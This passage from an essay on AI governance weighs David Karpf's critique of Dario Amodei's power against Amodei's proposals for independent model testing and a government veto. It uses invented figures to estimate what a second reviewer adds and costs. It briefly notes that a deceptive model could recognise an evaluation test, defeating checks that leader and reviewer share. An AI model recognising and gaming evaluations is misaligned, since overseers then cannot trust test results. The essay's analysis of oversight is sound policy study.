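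### Believing Amodei and denying him the power

David Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. But he concludes, in the words of the article's summary, that we should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

Karpf argues that commercial interest predictably warps good intentions, so the public should not depend on them. He also thinks outside monitoring fails without the force of law. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Invited evaluators remind Karpf more of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed in 2001. He adds that an industry should not design its own rules even if its leaders mean well, and he cites the former regulator Lina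 Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could already be far more aggressive.

If Karpf is right, evidence that Amodei means what he says would not support his sole authority, and neither would proof that he is better than Altman or Musk.

Amodei's reply is in his legislative proposals, some of which he published three months before Karpf's article. In June he compared AI models to aircraft and proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's accompanying framework would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies could not choose the most lenient. In November Amodei proposed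 that the government also be able to stop a training run inside a company, which Parekh called "something close to a license to train".

These proposals would take final authority away from Amodei in the most dangerous cases, at his own request. That is hard to reconcile with Karpf's claim that he wants the industry to regulate itself. The proposals also address the objection about shopping for evaluators more directly than anything Anthropic does now.

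Karpf's prediction that Amodei's proposals would change when they got in Anthropic's way has held up better. In June the company said that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict. The draft bill that leaked in October was hard to reconcile with that position, and Amodei took a stronger position again only after the leak.

Until the proposals become law, Amodei also keeps the power he says an agency should be able to overrule. He has voluntarily adopted a version of the proposal for embedded evaluators and a short version of the proposed waiting period, but not the proposal that would give someone else a veto. A leader worried about rivals could answer that a veto binding only Anthropic would slow the most careful company. That answer relies on the replacement argument, which a reviewer could consider before deciding whether to consent.

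### What a second veto adds and costs

Suppose a worried leader wrongly approves 10 percent of dangerous models and an unworried leader wrongly approves 30 percent. A reviewer with a veto also misses 30 percent, independently of the leader. With the reviewer, 3 percent of dangerous models get through under the worried leader (0.10 × 0.30) and 9 percent under the unworried one (0.30 × 0.30). On these invented figures, an unworried leader with a reviewer is slightly safer than a worried leader alone, and a worried leader with a reviewer lets through at most a third as many dangerous models as either.

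Much of this gain disappears if the leader and reviewer share assumptions. They may both rely on a test that a deceptive model can recognise, or have learned from the same people which dangers to look for. Suppose the reviewer misses 60 percent of the dangerous models that the leader has already passed. The figures rise to 6 percent for the worried leader and 18 percent for the unworried one. If the reviewer misses all of them, the figures are 10 and 30 percent, the same as with no reviewer. An unworried leader with a reviewer is safer than a worried leader alone only if the reviewer misses less than a third of the dangerous models that the unworried leader passes.

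Shared assumptions are a problem in this field. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the rules for financial auditors. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and its disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold shows that it does not simply repeat the company's views. But people with close social ties may still overlook the same danger, even when they disagree about a threshold.

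A second veto also blocks some safe models. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and the worried leader blocks 10 percent of safe models, the unworried leader 5 percent and the reviewer 20 percent. The table assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the leader's.

| Who decides | Dangerous models released, out of 10 | Safe models blocked, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried leader alone | 1 | 9 |
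| Worried leader and reviewer | 0.3 | 25.2 |
| Unworried leader alone | 3 | 4.5 |
| Unworried leader and reviewer | 0.9 | 21.6 |

At the worried leader's company, the reviewer prevents 0.7 dangerous releases and blocks 16.2 more safe models, or about 23 safe models for each dangerous release it prevents. The veto is worth having if a dangerous release is more than 23 times as bad as a blocked safe one. That is easily true if the danger is a pandemic, and probably false if it is an embarrassing chatbot. If only 2 models in 100 were dangerous, the reviewer would block 126 safe models for each dangerous release it prevents, which still seems worthwhile to prevent mass death. It therefore makes sense to use a second veto on the few decisions that could lead to a catastrophe. Often, a block will only delay a model by some weeks while the company improves its safeguards.

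The strongest argument in the table for letting a worried leader decide alone is that such a leader releases about as many dangerous models as an unworried leader with a reviewer, and blocks fewer than half as many safe ones. A board that was certain it had such a leader might reasonably think a reviewer would block too many safe models to be worth having, except for the gravest dangers. But a board can't tell a leader's error rate from their public warnings. If the leader is equally likely to be of either kind, a company without a reviewer releases 2 of its 10 dangerous models on average, and one with a reviewer releases 0.6. A reviewer would also still be there if a successor worried less.

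### The case for one accountable decider

Speed is the most obvious reason to leave the decision with one person. If a thief is copying a model's files, or a released model is helping an attack on a hospital, nobody should have to wait for a committee. This is a good reason to let one person stop something quickly, but a weaker reason to let one person release a model, since a new model can usually wait a few weeks. A company could let either the chief executive or the reviewer halt a model and require both to agree before releasing one, though requiring both would block some safe models, as shown above.

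Delay can still be harmful, for instance when a new model would help defend against ongoing attacks. A deadline for the reviewer would limit the delay, but it also weakens the check. A June 2026 critique, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected to a proposed framework in which a federal testing body, CAISI, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. Under that framework, developers may go ahead if CAISI has not finished in time. Suppose the reviewer in the example could block models but completed only half of the reviews before the deadline. Counting the unfinished reviews as misses, the reviewer would miss 65 percent of dangerous models, and the worried leader's figure would rise from 3 percent to 6.5 percent.

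Having one decider also makes it clear whom to blame. When two people must agree, each may assume the other has checked properly. Suppose the worried leader relaxes because a reviewer exists, and now passes 20 percent of dangerous models instead of 10. An independent reviewer who misses 30 percent of those still brings the total down to 6 percent, but one who misses 60 percent leaves it at 12, which is worse than the leader did alone. Weak review can therefore do harm, and a company that advertises its reviewers may gain public trust it hasn't earned.

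The same objection applies to captured reviewers. Evaluators may hope for a job at the company, as Karpf expects, or depend on it for access. Gyges points out that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". These are reasons to doubt that the present evaluators are an effective check, but also reasons to give reviewers more power and more secure positions, because a reviewer the chief executive can't dismiss has less to fear from refusing.

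A government agency would be harder for a company to capture, but politicians could capture it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in February 2026, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. An administration that could also block Anthropic's models might have threatened to do so. Amodei wants the power to block models limited to the four dangers, with protection against political favouritism, and his November proposals ask for a defined administrative process. Courts can enforce these limits, but slowly, and a company whose flagship model is blocked for six months may give in before it wins.

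Blame deters people only if someone can act on it, which is difficult when the leader controls the votes and impossible after a large enough catastrophe. Two people can also be held accountable if each must record, before a release, what evidence they saw and why they agreed. Investigators could then tell whether the chief executive ignored a warning or the reviewer never raised one.
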